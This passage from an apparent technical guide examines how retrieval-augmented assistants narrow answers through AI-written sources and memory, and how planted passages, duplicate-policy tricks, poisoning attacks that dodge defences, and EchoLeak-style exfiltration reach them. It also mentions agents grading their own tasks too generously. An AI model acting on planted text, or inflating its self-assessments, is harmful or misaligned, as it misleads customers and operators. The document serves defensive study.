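|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 68.2 | 68.4 |
| 33 | 42.9 | 45.1 | 69.5 | 70.2 |
| 50 | 68.1 | 76.0 | 69.1 | 70.9 |
| 67 | 81.0 | 80.0 | 67.7 | 70.2 |

When half the pool was AI-written, AI-written pages made up 68 percent of the top ten results for BM25 and 76 percent for the LLM ranker, compared with the 50 percent expected from random selection. Accuracy hardly changed, partly because 67 percent of the AI-written articles contained the right answer, compared with 52 percent of the original pages. An operator who monitored only accuracy would therefore have missed the change in sources.

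BM25 preferred the AI-written articles here but leaned towards human text in the earlier study. The two results are compatible because Yu and colleagues had told the model to include distinctive keywords from the original pages, which raises a BM25 score. They infer a loss of diversity from the share of AI-written sources, but did not measure how varied the answers were. The inference is plausible because every new article recombined the same ten pages. But the original pages came from current Google results, so some may have been AI-written too.

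A second experiment used misleading articles with altered names and numbers. When these made up half the pool, BM25 gave them 24 percent of the top ten places, while the LLM ranker excluded nearly all of them. The rankers therefore kept out poor AI text much better than competent AI text. However, the misleading articles weren't tailored to a particular ranker, and the tailored attacks described earlier often got through.

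### When a model retrieves its own answers

Druck and Smith, whose work dates from August 2026, studied a tighter loop, in which a model retrieves articles based on its own answers. A person who asks a chatbot for the best laptops and publishes the reply as a buying guide creates such a source. The researchers started with pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited for 1,019 questions. In each round, a model answered the same question ten times, and the researchers had it expand one or more of those answers into articles. They used the articles in three ways:

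- **Replace All** replaced every reference with a new article in each round, for 10 rounds.
- **Replace One** replaced one original reference per round, for up to 20 rounds.
- **Search** added one article per round to a pool that kept all the original pages, for up to 30 rounds. A retriever then chose the ten best pieces of text from the pool.

The definition of collapse depended on the question. For questions asking for a comparison of named things, such as restaurants or streamers, the answers counted as collapsed if all ten named exactly the same ones. For other open questions, such as how to improve a personal brand, GPT-5.2 judged ten pairs of answers, and the answers counted as collapsed if the two in every pair were paraphrases of each other.

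Of 1,528 simulations, 1,216 ended in collapse, or 79.6 percent. These are the results for questions about named things.

| Design | Model | Questions | Collapsed at start | Collapsed at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace All | GPT-5.2 Chat | 101 | 3.0% | 88.1% |
| Replace One | GPT-5.2 Chat | 101 | 3.0% | 88.1% |
| Replace One | Gemini 3 Pro | 60 | 3.3% | 80.0% |
| Replace One | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60 | 1.7% | 91.7% |
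| Search | GPT-5.2 Chat | 101 | 2.0% | 77.2% |
| Search | GPT-5.2 | 742 | 7.0% | 73.9% |

The Search design is the most realistic because the new articles have to compete with the original pages to be retrieved. A control run without new articles did not collapse. Questions whose first answers named more items collapsed less often, though the correlation was modest (−0.34). Longer passages made collapse faster and more likely, so an operator's choice of passage length can affect the variety of answers as well as their accuracy.

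Chance explains part of the result. Suppose 2 of 10 answers name a certain laptop. An article based on one randomly chosen answer will leave it out with probability

1 − 2/10 = 0.8

The next answers draw on this article, so they will probably name the laptop less often, which makes the next article even more likely to omit it. If the article includes the laptop, its share will probably rise. If answers named each item, on average, exactly as often as the sources did, the laptop would eventually appear in every answer in about 20 percent of runs and in none in the rest. Consistent with this, when Druck and Smith ran a question about the best Twitch streamers nine times, different streamers remained each time.

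By this reasoning, an item in all ten first answers should never drop out, but such items did so 7 to 10 percent of the time. Some may have been items that the model doesn't always name, since an item it names 90 percent of the time will still appear in all ten answers 35 percent of the time. The model may also have dropped items for reasons unrelated to chance.

### Why one article has so much influence

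Replacing a single article had nearly as much effect as replacing all of them. After one round of Replace One, when the new article was only 10 to 20 percent of the references, 22.8 percent of the questions about named things had collapsed, compared with 28.7 percent for Replace All.

The models cited these self-authored articles far more often than other pages. In that round, the citation rate was 38.9 percent for these articles, 9.4 percent for original pages that a detector classed as AI-written, and 7.4 percent for human pages. AI writing alone doesn't explain the effect, because about 40 percent of the original references were AI-written, yet few questions had collapsed at the start.

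Quality explains some of the gap in citation rates. GPT-5.2 rated every reference from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, and the self-authored articles scored higher on most of them, especially on answering the question directly. When Druck and Smith compared only references with top marks for directness, organization and relevance, the gap narrowed, but the citation rate was still 38.2 percent for self-authored articles, against 13.3 percent for the others. In a statistical model that adjusted for all eight ratings, self-authorship added about 26 percentage points to the citation rate.

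Druck and Smith suggest that models favour their own work, but other evidence points to a wider preference for AI-written text. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) re-examined data from a well-known study of this bias and found no detectable preference for a model's own text over other models' text. Druck and Smith did not test whether one model over-cites another's articles, and such a test would help to settle the question. A simpler explanation is that each article grew out of an answer that already combined all the references, so it can support more of the next answer's claims than any single original page. The ratings for thoroughness may not fully capture this advantage.

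The cause determines whether an operator could slow the loop by using a different model to write the shop's buying guides. That would work if models favour only their own text, but not if any AI-written summary has the same advantage.

### What the simulations leave out

The simulations add no new human writing, while on the real web people keep publishing reviews and reporting news. Each new article answers the same question the model will be asked next, which makes it unusually relevant. The published articles all come from one model, and for cost reasons the researchers ran most questions only once. The researchers work at Graphite Growth, a search-marketing firm whose clients want to know how AI answers choose brands. These limitations don't invalidate the experiments, but the 79.6 percent collapse rate applies to simulations built to contain a loop and doesn't estimate how many answers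 have collapsed on the web.

The problem may also be harder to detect in practice. If a journalist asks a chatbot for a list of the best films and then writes the article without AI, the article still passes on the model's choices, but a filter for AI-written text would not flag it. Even a filter that misses only a few articles may not help much, since a single article was enough to start a collapse in many of the simulations.

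Several models sharing one web might keep answers more varied, but the evidence is mixed. *LLM Web Dynamics* (2025), as Druck and Smith describe it, simulated a network of models that exchanged text through a shared retrieval database and grew more alike over time. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, found that several models trained on different data resisted decline better than one. A single model did best in the first few rounds of retraining, but four did best over ten rounds as a whole. The study retrained small models on the models' combined output and measured how well they predicted ordinary text, so the result may not carry over to retrieval.

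### Memory as a smaller loop

An assistant with memory can create the same kind of loop without publishing anything. The shop's assistant recommends a brand, saves a case note about it, and retrieves the note when another customer asks a similar question. An earlier section described how planted instructions can spread from note to note, and harmless preferences can spread the same way.

In *MemBubble*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how stored preferences affect later answers. They took 1,000 preferences from real conversations and wrote open questions on the same subject but for a different situation. For example, someone who uses Python for one kind of program might ask which language suits another kind. Six models answered each question ten times, with and without five memory systems, and another model grouped the answers that would be equally useful to the user.

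On average, memory reduced the entropy of the answers by 34.1 percent. With memory, about 34 percent of questions received the same kind of answer in all ten attempts, compared with 6 percent without it. For GPT-6 Sol with the memory system Mem0, average entropy fell from 1.46 to 0.67 bits, equivalent to a drop from about 2.8 equally common answers to 1.6.

Giving the models the complete conversation history raised entropy by only 2.4 percent on average compared with no memory, so the narrowing came mainly from selection. A memory system picks out the preference that matches the question and presents it without most of the unrelated conversation. The systems that narrowed the answers most also produced more answers that followed the stored preference, even though the new question didn't call for it.

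Longer histories weakened the effect. With a system called MemoryBank, the average number of different answers fell by 1.31 when the history contained only the conversation with the preference, and by 0.67 when it included up to 100 others. New users may therefore get the narrowest answers. With plain retrieval of old conversations, raising k from 1 to 20 reduced the loss from 1.27 to 0.88, but no setting removed it, and neither did making the model's word choice more random.

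Users want some of this narrowing from a personal assistant. Tan and colleagues used fixed histories, so their experiment shows the effect of a single round, not what happens as new answers are added to the memory.

In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) gave 25 agents different roles and opinions on a disputed topic and ran them in a loop for ten rounds. When each agent saw only its own previous reply, the variance of the agents' opinions fell by 44 percent on average. When the agents read each other's text, their opinions ended up even closer in 98 of 108 comparisons. This is only indirect evidence about a deployed assistant, because the agents ran on small open models and received their previous replies directly instead of through a retriever. The agents' opinions also converged with one another, which is different from one agent returning to the same subject.

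Self-assessment can strengthen such a loop. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) examines agents that grade their own finished tasks, store the grades, and later reuse past cases as examples. If an agent gives a wrong answer a good grade, it may later retrieve that answer as an example to follow. The shop's case notes should therefore record whether the customer's problem was solved, not just whether the assistant thought so.

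### Why retrieval can also widen answers

Wright and colleagues found a gain in variety instead, but their models read shuffled search results from many writers. In the collapse experiments, the answering model wrote the new text itself, and each question stayed the same. Retrieval can add only the variety that the corpus contains and the search returns.

Who wrote the corpus therefore matters more than whether retrieval is on. Retrieving customer reviews can add opinions and experiences that the model lacks, while retrieving buying guides that the model wrote earlier mostly returns its own choices, with the less common ones already missing. None of these studies compares closed-book answers with retrieval as the AI-written share of a corpus rises, so the share at which retrieval starts to reduce variety is unknown. The shop can look for it by repeating the previous section's measurements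 with and without its AI-written guides and case notes in the index.

An operator who removes AI-written articles to restore variety could lose some correct answers. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, the AI-written articles were correct more often than the pages they displaced.

### Fewer pages for an attacker to influence

Narrow sourcing also makes an attacker's job easier. Suppose the shop's customers ask 100 different questions about laptops and the system retrieves five pages for each, so it has 500 places to fill.

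| | Pages retrieved | Questions that retrieve each page | Fewest pages needed to reach 50 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied sources | 250 | 2 | 25 |
| Narrow sources | 20 | 25 | 2 |

These invented figures are based on an attacker who can edit any of the pages. In practice, an outsider can't easily change a Reuters report, so concentration on such outlets may make an attack harder. Among the 25 sites that Allaham and Diakopoulos found most often, government websites received 33 percent of the citations, Wikipedia 15.2 percent, and social media, including Reddit and YouTube, 8.8 percent. Wikipedia and social media are the easier targets. In the Reddit experiment described earlier, one user-written page per topic was enough to reach most of one system's reports.

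An attacker can also benefit from the loop. If a planted claim gets into an answer and someone turns that answer into an article, the claim gains a second source that looks independent. An attacker might also have the target model write the planted page, hoping it will more readily cite text in its own style. Druck and Smith's articles all kept the model's original answer, so it isn't known whether an article with a changed answer would still have the advantage. A tester can find out by replacing one product name in one of the system's answers, turning that answer into an article, and adding it to a private copy of the index.

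## Retrieving a wider range of sources without letting in planted text

The shop's assistant recommends fewer brands with retrieval on than with it off, possibly because the system retrieves the same few reviews for similar questions. The shop can change how the system selects passages so that answers draw on more sources. But a method that favours unusual passages may also favour planted ones, since planted text often makes claims that no honest source makes.

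### Four ways to widen the selection

Removing duplicates makes room for other texts. Software can find exact copies by comparing the words and near-copies by comparing embeddings, then keep one of each. An attacker could exploit this by copying the shop's return policy and changing only "30 days" to "7 days". The two embeddings would be almost identical, so software that keeps the higher-ranked copy might drop the genuine policy. The software should instead keep the copy from the more trusted source.

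The shop can also limit how many passages come from one site or author. A per-site limit treats a forum with thousands of writers as one source, and an attacker can get around a per-author limit by opening more accounts.

A system can also search with several versions of the question and merge the results. Rewordings tend to find the same passages, so the versions should cover different topics. For a question about the best laptop, separate searches about battery life, repairs and second-hand laptops should add more variety than three rewordings of the question.

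Maximal marginal relevance (MMR), which Carbonell and Goldstein introduced in 1998, builds the list one passage at a time. It takes the most relevant passage first, then repeatedly adds the passage d with the highest score:

score(d) = λ × Rel(d, q) − (1 − λ) × max Sim(d, s), over the passages s already chosen

Rel is the passage's relevance to the question q, and Sim is its similarity to a passage already on the list. Only the highest Sim counts. The weight λ runs from 0 to 1, and when λ is 1, MMR gives the ordinary ranking. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the list contains one passage.

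| Candidate | Relevance | Overlap with the first passage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copy of the first passage | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.44 − 0.475 = −0.035 |
| Different passage | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.35 − 0.15 = 0.20 |

MMR takes the different passage, although it is less relevant. With these figures, the near-copy would win only if λ were above about 0.78.

### When MMR improves factual answers

LangChain and LlamaIndex, two widely used toolkits for building RAG systems, offer MMR as a simple switch without guidance on when to use it. *Finding the Right Balance* (Brouillette, Kagabo and colleagues, 2026) tested when MMR helps. Its main experiment used 7,405 HotpotQA questions, each of which needs facts from two pages. The system chose five passages from about 100 candidates. The researchers then added near-copies with shuffled sentences, half of them made from the pages that held the needed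 facts.

The table shows the percentage of needed pages found and the percentage of exactly right answers from a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Selection | Clean: pages found | Clean: right answers | Many near-copies: pages found | Many near-copies: right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ranking | 78.7 | 50.8 | 52.6 | 41.7 |
| MMR, weight 0.7 | 72.8 | 47.6 | 74.6 | 47.8 |
| MMR only when needed | 78.7 | 50.8 | 74.3 | 47.8 |

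MMR lowered accuracy on clean candidates because it replaced useful passages with less relevant ones. It did worse at a weight of 0.5, finding only 58.6 percent of the needed pages. It began to help once 0.12 to 0.30 percent of the candidate pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95, which is only about 6 to 15 of the 4,950 pairs among 100 passages.

The last row of the table uses a rule that decides for each question whether to use MMR. The system calculates the effective number of distinct passages in the ordinary top five, much like the effective number of claims but based on similarities between embeddings. If the result is lower than the number of facts the question needs, the system uses MMR. It did so for fewer than 1 percent of questions with clean candidates and 93 percent of questions with many near-copies among the candidates.

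These gains depend on copies crowding out a page needed for the answer, and the researchers placed their copies to cause this. When they split pages into heavily overlapping pieces, as many working systems do, MMR's lead on HotpotQA was only 1.6 points. Using the rule also requires knowing how many facts a question needs, which the researchers took from the test sets' annotations. They left out questions for which variety is the goal, so their results apply to a customer's factual question but not to "which laptop should I buy?"

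MMR can even remove the opposing view. On ArguAna, where the task is to find the counter-argument to a given argument, it cut the ranking score from 38.3 to 0.2 out of 100. Brouillette and colleagues explain that the counter-argument's embedding is very close to the query's, so a method that moves away from the query loses it. Different embeddings therefore don't guarantee different opinions. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) makes the same point about defences that group passages by meaning, where accurate passages that all take one side can look like ordinary material on the topic.

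### Copies, paraphrases and independent documents

Duplicates take up space, but they might help a model by reinforcing a fact. Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* with 1,900 questions about invented events, which the models could not have learned about in training. Each original document alone was enough for GPT-4o to answer the question. The varied set contained a news article, a blog post, a social media post, a corporate text and an encyclopedia entry. The table shows the percentage of right answers for the two largest of the four models.

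| Documents supplied | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| One original | 72.6 | 68.9 |
| One AI paraphrase | 66.9 | 66.7 |
| Five copies of the original | 72.1 | 68.2 |
| Five AI paraphrases | 71.6 | 67.7 |
| Five documents of different genres | 87.8 | 80.1 |

Copies and paraphrases made little difference, except for small gains in the smallest model. Documents of different genres raised accuracy by 11 to 24 percentage points, depending on the model. The gain remained for Llama 3.1 8B when none of the documents contained the answer's wording.

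Ross and colleagues attribute the gain to the variety of genres, but it may come largely from including one especially clear document. With only an encyclopedia entry, Gemma answered 82.4 percent of 551 questions correctly, slightly more than with all five genres. With only a social media post, it answered 58.1 percent of a different 551 correctly. The comparison is rough because the questions differ, but it suggests that an operator should check which sources improve the answers before adding more kinds of source.

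The documents in this test didn't disagree with one another, and repetition matters more when documents do. Ross and colleagues cite an experiment in which paraphrases of one document changed a model's belief more readily than the same number of independent documents. In another, exact repetition from a single source influenced models as strongly as real agreement between sources. An attacker can therefore benefit from repeating a disputed claim, even though repeating an undisputed fact has little effect.

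### DIVERGE

For open questions, changing the selection of passages may not be enough. Hu, Tandon and Arora (2026), in *DIVERGE*, built a system that looks for a new viewpoint each time it answers a question:

1. It searches the web, answers the question and lists the viewpoints in the answer.
2. It identifies a viewpoint that its earlier answers have not covered and writes a search query for it.
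3. It ranks the results with an extended form of MMR, which penalizes overlap both with passages already chosen for this answer and with those used for earlier ones.
4. It answers from the new viewpoint, revises the answer so that it still fits the original question, and returns to step 2.

The researchers tested four models on 100 open-ended questions from each of two collections and produced ten answers per question. These are the results for GPT-5.1 on Infinity-Chat, a collection based on real conversations. A language model rated quality from 1 to 5.

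| Method | Claims that don't repeat another | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 47.4% | 4.59 |
| Ordinary retrieval | 46.5% | 4.45 |
| Retrieval with MMR | 47.5% | 4.43 |
| Retrieval with reworded queries | 44.5% | 4.45 |
| DIVERGE | 77.0% | 4.46 |

Across all the tests, DIVERGE roughly doubled variety compared with closed-book answers, while quality fell by less than 2 percent on average. MMR alone changed the share of distinct claims by between −1.6 and +2.6 percentage points compared with ordinary retrieval. Shuffling the passages raised that share by 1 to 7 points in all eight combinations of model and collection, and takes almost no effort to try.

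Ordinary retrieval did not widen the answers here as it did for Wright and colleagues, who measured variety differently and shuffled the search results.

Ten answers from DIVERGE cost about $0.18, compared with $0.07 for ordinary retrieval. Both took about half an hour, mostly because of the web searches. In a sample of 30 poor answers, 40 percent had partly strayed from what the user wanted.

Hu and colleagues' design could increase exposure to planted text, though they did not test for this. A search for a neglected viewpoint may find few good honest matches, and Chang and colleagues found that questions with few such matches are the easiest to attack. To vary its answers between customers, the shop would also need a shared record of the viewpoints already used, and planted text could enter that record the same way it enters any other memory.

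### Why consensus and variety conflict

Suppose ten passages discuss the main drawback of a laptop. Seven say its battery life is short (A), two say it is hard to repair (B), and one planted review says it is a fire risk (C). The table compares three ways of choosing which passages the model reads.

| Rule | Passages kept | Share for A | Share for B | Share for C | Effective number of claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
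| Keep everything | 10 | 70% | 20% | 10% | 2.2 |
| Keep the majority | 7 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1 |
| Keep one passage per claim | 3 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 3 |

The majority rule removes the planted claim but also the useful warning about repairs. The diversity rule keeps that warning but raises the planted claim's share of the context from a tenth to a third. It also has the best diversity score, so an operator shouldn't judge a system by that score alone. Both B and C are rare, so a rule based only on how common a claim is can't separate them.

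This example is hypothetical, but two studies have tested MMR against planted text. In *Epistemic Bias Injection*, Wu and Saxena (2025) planted accurate but one-sided passages for 452 controversial questions. When they planted five or ten passages per question, those passages took nearly all of the top five places under ordinary ranking. MMR with a weight of 0.5 cut their share almost fivefold, though they still held over 19 percent of the places. MMR also lost 47 to 65 percent of the relevant passages that ordinary ranking had found before the attack. By the researchers' figures, the answers still shifted about two thirds as far towards the attacker's side as they did without a defence.

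In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026), Sung, Zhou and colleagues planted five documents for each of 623 queries, each containing the full query. At least one planted document reached the top ten for 100 percent of queries on one collection and 91 percent on the other. Using maximal marginal relevance (MMR) at a weight of 0.7 changed neither figure. MMR always takes the most relevant passage first, and that passage may well be one that copies the query. These figures don't show whether MMR reduced the number of planted documents in the top ten, and the researchers did not generate answers.

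These results suggest that MMR can reduce the number of similar planted passages retrieved but can't be relied on to keep them all out. There is no reason to expect it to block a single planted passage like C, which overlaps little with the honest ones. An attacker who plants many passages can also vary the evidence and style across them to avoid the penalty for overlap, as Wu and Saxena did.

Defences that use majority voting have the opposite weakness. Gong and colleagues left them out of their tests of slanted opinions because favouring the majority can amplify polarization. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) studied debates between models instead of retrieval, but it gives a rough idea of how often a majority can be wrong. It found that the single dissenter was right in 25.5 percent of two-to-one splits.

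A majority rule may not even remove C. If it counts exact wording, seven honest answers phrased in seven ways get one vote each, and two identical planted answers win with two. *SMSR* (2026) describes this effect in attacks on agent memory. Counting verdicts instead of wording cut the attack's success rate by a factor of about 2.5, to 37.8 percent.

### Choices that ease the conflict

**The software can count independent sources instead of passages**, after grouping the passages by publisher, author and shared text. If all seven passages for A repeat one press release, A has one source, while B may have two. This fails when an attacker makes planted passages look independent. *Divide and Doubt* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that gives each planted passage a different style and line of support, and adds one that casts doubt on the evidence for the right answer. The attack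 matched or outperformed earlier ones in most tests, with the largest gains against defences that look for clusters or contradictions.

**One option is to seek variety only among sources of known origin.** The shop could reserve places for its own manual, independent test reports and reviews by verified buyers, and allow at most one passage from anywhere else. This leaves out honest new sources, and a known source can still carry planted text, such as a false review by someone who bought the laptop. Merely ranking reliable sources higher is a weaker measure. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports a test with ten queries in which this reduced the average rate of planted documents only from 0.32 to 0.28, and the rate rose for two queries. An attacker who can choose the source label can avoid being ranked lower.

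The assistant could **show the disagreement to the customer** by saying that most sources mention the battery, two mention repairs, and one unconfirmed review reports a fire risk. The customer then learns about the repairs without mistaking the fire risk for an established fact, but the assistant has still spread the false claim. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions* (2026) argues for presenting opinions in proportion to how common they are in the corpus, and accepts that this could surface fringe or harmful views. An attacker can also change the proportions by planting more text. If the search finds only one side, the assistant has no disagreement to show, and a better prompt can't supply the missing passages. Showing disagreement also doesn't stop an injected instruction, which the model may follow before it writes anything to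 the customer.

**The shop's software can mark or down-weight text the assistant wrote.** It can label each buying guide and case note when the assistant writes it, and compare web pages with logs of the assistant's earlier answers. It should not count these texts as independent support. When a guide cites a review, the software can retrieve the review instead. Ross and colleagues' results support this, since all four models answered less accurately from a single AI paraphrase than from the original document. The collapse experiments described earlier showed that a single self-authored article can narrow later answers.

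Lowering a text's score may not keep it out. Suppose the shop multiplies the relevance of its own guides by 0.8. A guide with a relevance of 0.90 falls to 0.72, behind a review at 0.75, but it still ranks first if the best review has 0.60. Limiting each answer to one self-authored passage works in both cases. Neither measure catches an article that a person wrote from a chatbot's list, a rewritten answer that no longer resembles the log, or planted text that a person or a different model wrote.

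### Testing variety and exposure together

The shop should measure both effects on the same private copy, because an improvement in one can hide a loss in the other. These invented results are for 100 questions about which laptop to buy, with one planted review adapted to each version of the system.

| Selection | Effective number of brands | Questions with the planted review in the final five |
|---|---|---|
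| Current system | 3.0 | 58 |
| MMR over all sources | 4.6 | 66 |
| MMR over known sources, with at most one other passage | 4.2 | 31 |

The rise from 58 to 66 could be chance, but the fall to 31 is probably too large to be. The third version loses a little variety but is much less exposed to planted text. The shop should still read the answers to the 31 remaining questions, because when the planted review is the only passage from outside the known sources, the model may present it as a valuable second opinion.

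## Deciding when to turn retrieval off

The shop's best selection rule still let the planted review reach the model for 31 of 100 questions. Instead of adding another filter, the shop could turn off some or all of its retrieval. The options range from excluding one source to answering closed-book, without any retrieved text, and several large products already have settings for most of them.

### Excluding one source

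Since July 2026, administrators of Microsoft 365 Copilot have been able to exclude up to 1,000 web domains from its answers (Microsoft, *Domain exclusion for web grounding*, 2026). The feature is off by default. It works against sites the operator already distrusts, but an attacker can get around it by registering a new domain.

Operators should test a block list before relying on it. In *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, a developer on OpenAI's forum reports that blocked domains still appeared among the sources in 13 of 213 test cases. One developer's report doesn't establish a general fault, but operators can repeat the check with their own lists.

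For a company's own files, Microsoft offers Restricted Content Discovery, which hides a SharePoint site (a shared file area) from company-wide search and from Copilot. People with access can still open the files. Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content* warns that overusing the setting leaves Copilot with less to draw on and leads to inaccurate or incomplete results. The setting is also too slow for an emergency, because a change to a site with more than 500,000 items can take over a week to reach Copilot. It doesn't apply when a user asks Copilot to summarize an open document. It also used to exempt files that a user had recently opened, but Microsoft was removing that exemption in August 2026, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Restricted Content Discovery Gets a Makeover* (2026).

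EchoLeak used email from outside the company. Administrators can now exclude all such email from Copilot, although the control is still in preview and off by default. Microsoft has moved the general release from January to June 2027, according to *DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (2026), a notice updated on November 6.

Office 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) describes a test of a preview feature that blocks Copilot from using email sent from outside the organization. With the block on, a message from Google stayed in the inbox, but Copilot could no longer find it. The block also covers messages that arrived before the administrator turned it on, so the same prompt can produce a different answer the next day. Mail from a sister company counts as external if that company has its own Microsoft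 365 account. The article suggests blocking external mail only for likely targets, such as executives, because customers and partners send so much useful information by email.

### Allowing only listed sources

An allow list is stricter, because it keeps out every source that nobody has approved, including sites that don't exist yet. Microsoft is about to remove its version for SharePoint, Restricted SharePoint Search, which limits company-wide search and Copilot to up to 100 approved sites. Even with this limit, Copilot can still use a person's own email and chats, along with up to 2,000 files that the person has used, received directly or could find on frequently visited sites, according to Microsoft's *Restricted SharePoint Search*.

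Microsoft stopped accepting new users of Restricted SharePoint Search on July 31, 2026, and will shut it down on January 31, 2027. Microsoft's *Retirement of Restricted SharePoint Search* (2026) warns that restricted content may become discoverable again if administrators do nothing, because the company won't transfer their settings. It recommends Restricted Content Discovery as a replacement, though Berry's *Restricted SharePoint Search Retiring Jan. 2027* (2026) notes that this may require extra licences. With the replacement, Copilot includes a new site until somebody excludes it, whereas the old feature left the site out until an administrator approved it.

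### Using stored copies of web pages

A system can also search stored copies of web pages instead of the live web. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* describes such a setting for organizations with strict rules on data. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, offers a similar option for models on its Bedrock platform and requires a separate permission for live access. According to OpenAI's documentation, its coding agent Codex searches stored pages by default but switches to live results if the user gives it full access to the computer. A user who grants that access and wants to keep the safeguard of stored search has to set the search mode separately.

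Stored pages help mainly because they avoid requests for live pages, which can carry data out, as when EchoLeak put private details into an image address. An attacker also can't change a page after the provider has stored it. But the copy keeps any text planted before then, and it may remain available after the site's owner has deleted the original. The main drawback is that stored pages can be out of date, which matters because recent events are one of the best reasons to search.

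### Searching only when the model is unsure

In adaptive retrieval, the system searches only for questions that seem to need it. The FLARE system from the earlier benchmark drafts the next sentence of its answer and searches only if the model gave a low probability to a word in the draft. Commercial models often decide for themselves whether to search. With OpenAI's web search tool, for example, the model does this based on the prompt.

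FLARE resisted the attacks in that benchmark but lost accuracy when the store was good. Part of the loss comes from facts the model is confidently wrong about. The version of GPT-4o that answered that Ricky Hatton was alive could decide whether to search.

Adaptive retrieval also protects least where planted text is most effective. If a model searched for only 40 percent of questions, its exposure would fall by 60 percent if planted text were spread evenly over all questions, but an attacker can choose an obscure product or a private fact, for which the model will nearly always search. Adaptive retrieval mostly removes searches on well-known subjects, where the model's own knowledge already gave some protection.

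### Blocking actions and outgoing data

The next step is to leave some retrieval on but limit what an attack can achieve. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode does this for people and organizations with sensitive data. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* says most users don't need it. The table is based on OpenAI's current help page, *Lockdown Mode*.

| Feature | With Lockdown Mode on |
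|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored pages only; results may be limited, missing or out of date |
| Images | ChatGPT can't fetch them from the web and may not display them in ordinary answers |
| Deep research and agent mode | Off |
| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor | No network access |
| Files | ChatGPT can't download files, but users can still upload them |
| Memory | No change |
| Codex | No change to network access |

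These restrictions aim to stop data from leaving, which is the last stage of a data theft. OpenAI states that instructions planted in a stored page or an uploaded file can still change an answer or make it less accurate. In workplaces that manage their own accounts, administrators also have to review connected apps, because Lockdown Mode doesn't turn all of them off. The help page advises against allowing any action by an untrusted app, or any action by a trusted app if an attacker might be able to see its effects. Lockdown Mode also removes most of what makes ChatGPT's agent and research features useful, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*.

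According to a Microsoft notice, Copilot skips the web search and answers from internal sources when a user's prompt contains sensitive data. This keeps the data out of search queries, and it also means that Copilot doesn't bring in web pages when answering those prompts.

### Turning off memory, then everything

Turning memory off means the assistant stops both saving notes and reading the ones it has. If an operator stops only the saving, the assistant keeps using any planted notes. A milder option is to stop saving only while the context contains text from outsiders, so the assistant can still learn from its users. Without memory, users have to repeat their preferences and an agent can't reuse what it learned from an earlier task, but answers should become more varied, given how much memory narrowed them in Tan and colleagues' tests.

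Microsoft also lets administrators turn off Copilot's web search for particular users or groups, or only in the mode that works with company files. Union County's *Understanding web search in Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat*, a local government's help page, explains that without the paid add-on, Copilot then answers from the language model alone. With the add-on, Copilot can still search company files and email, so turning off web search doesn't turn off retrieval.

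Companies in the incidents described earlier, such as Slack, Microsoft and Superhuman, mostly repaired the flaw and kept retrieval on. We therefore can't use these incidents to compare the same product before and after a full shut-off, and evidence on the benefits and drawbacks of turning retrieval off has to come from experiments.

### What the operator loses

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested five open models on 1,000 harmless questions from MIRAGE, a test set for retrieval systems. The models answered closed-book (without retrieved text), then with a passage that contained the answer, and then with a mix of useful and distracting passages. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

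| Model | Closed-book | Mixed passages | Passage with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.3 | 30.2 | 90.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.5 | 20.4 | 87.8 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 4.2 | 28.3 | 84.4 |
| Phi-4 14B | 9.6 | 33.3 | 91.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.6 | 24.1 | 82.4 |

On average, retrieval added 82 percentage points when it supplied the right passage but 22 when it supplied a mixture. An operator with a poor retriever loses much less by turning retrieval off. These models are small, and larger ones would probably answer more of the questions without retrieval.

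Retrieval may not improve answers about well-known facts. In the TrustRAG tests described earlier, the model did about as well on Natural Questions without retrieval as with it. Retrieval matters more for recent events. On trending queries, GPT-4o covered 21 points more of the main concepts when it always searched than when it decided for itself whether to search. The model can't answer questions about private facts, such as the shop's return policy, without retrieval, so when retrieval is off, the assistant should say that it can't look up the answer.

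An average over all questions hides these differences, so the shop should measure the gain separately for each kind of question. With 200 questions, accuracies of 80 percent with retrieval and 60 percent without it would put the true gain roughly between 11 and 29 points.

Closed-book answers also can't cite a passage for readers to check. In Wright and colleagues' experiment, turning retrieval off would have reduced the variety of claims by about 41 percent.

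### What the operator gains

Turning retrieval off keeps planted text in the corpus from affecting the answer. Some models also refuse harmful requests more reliably without retrieval, even when nobody has tampered with the documents.

In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions, with and without five paragraphs from Wikipedia. Eight of the models gave markedly more unsafe answers with retrieval. For Llama-3-8B, retrieval raised the share of unsafe answers from 0.3 to 9.2 percent. The documents explain only a small part of this increase, because only 5.3 percent of the retrieved sets contained a harmful answer to the question. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers for those sets and for the rest.

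| Model | Closed-book | Harmless documents | Harmful documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 |
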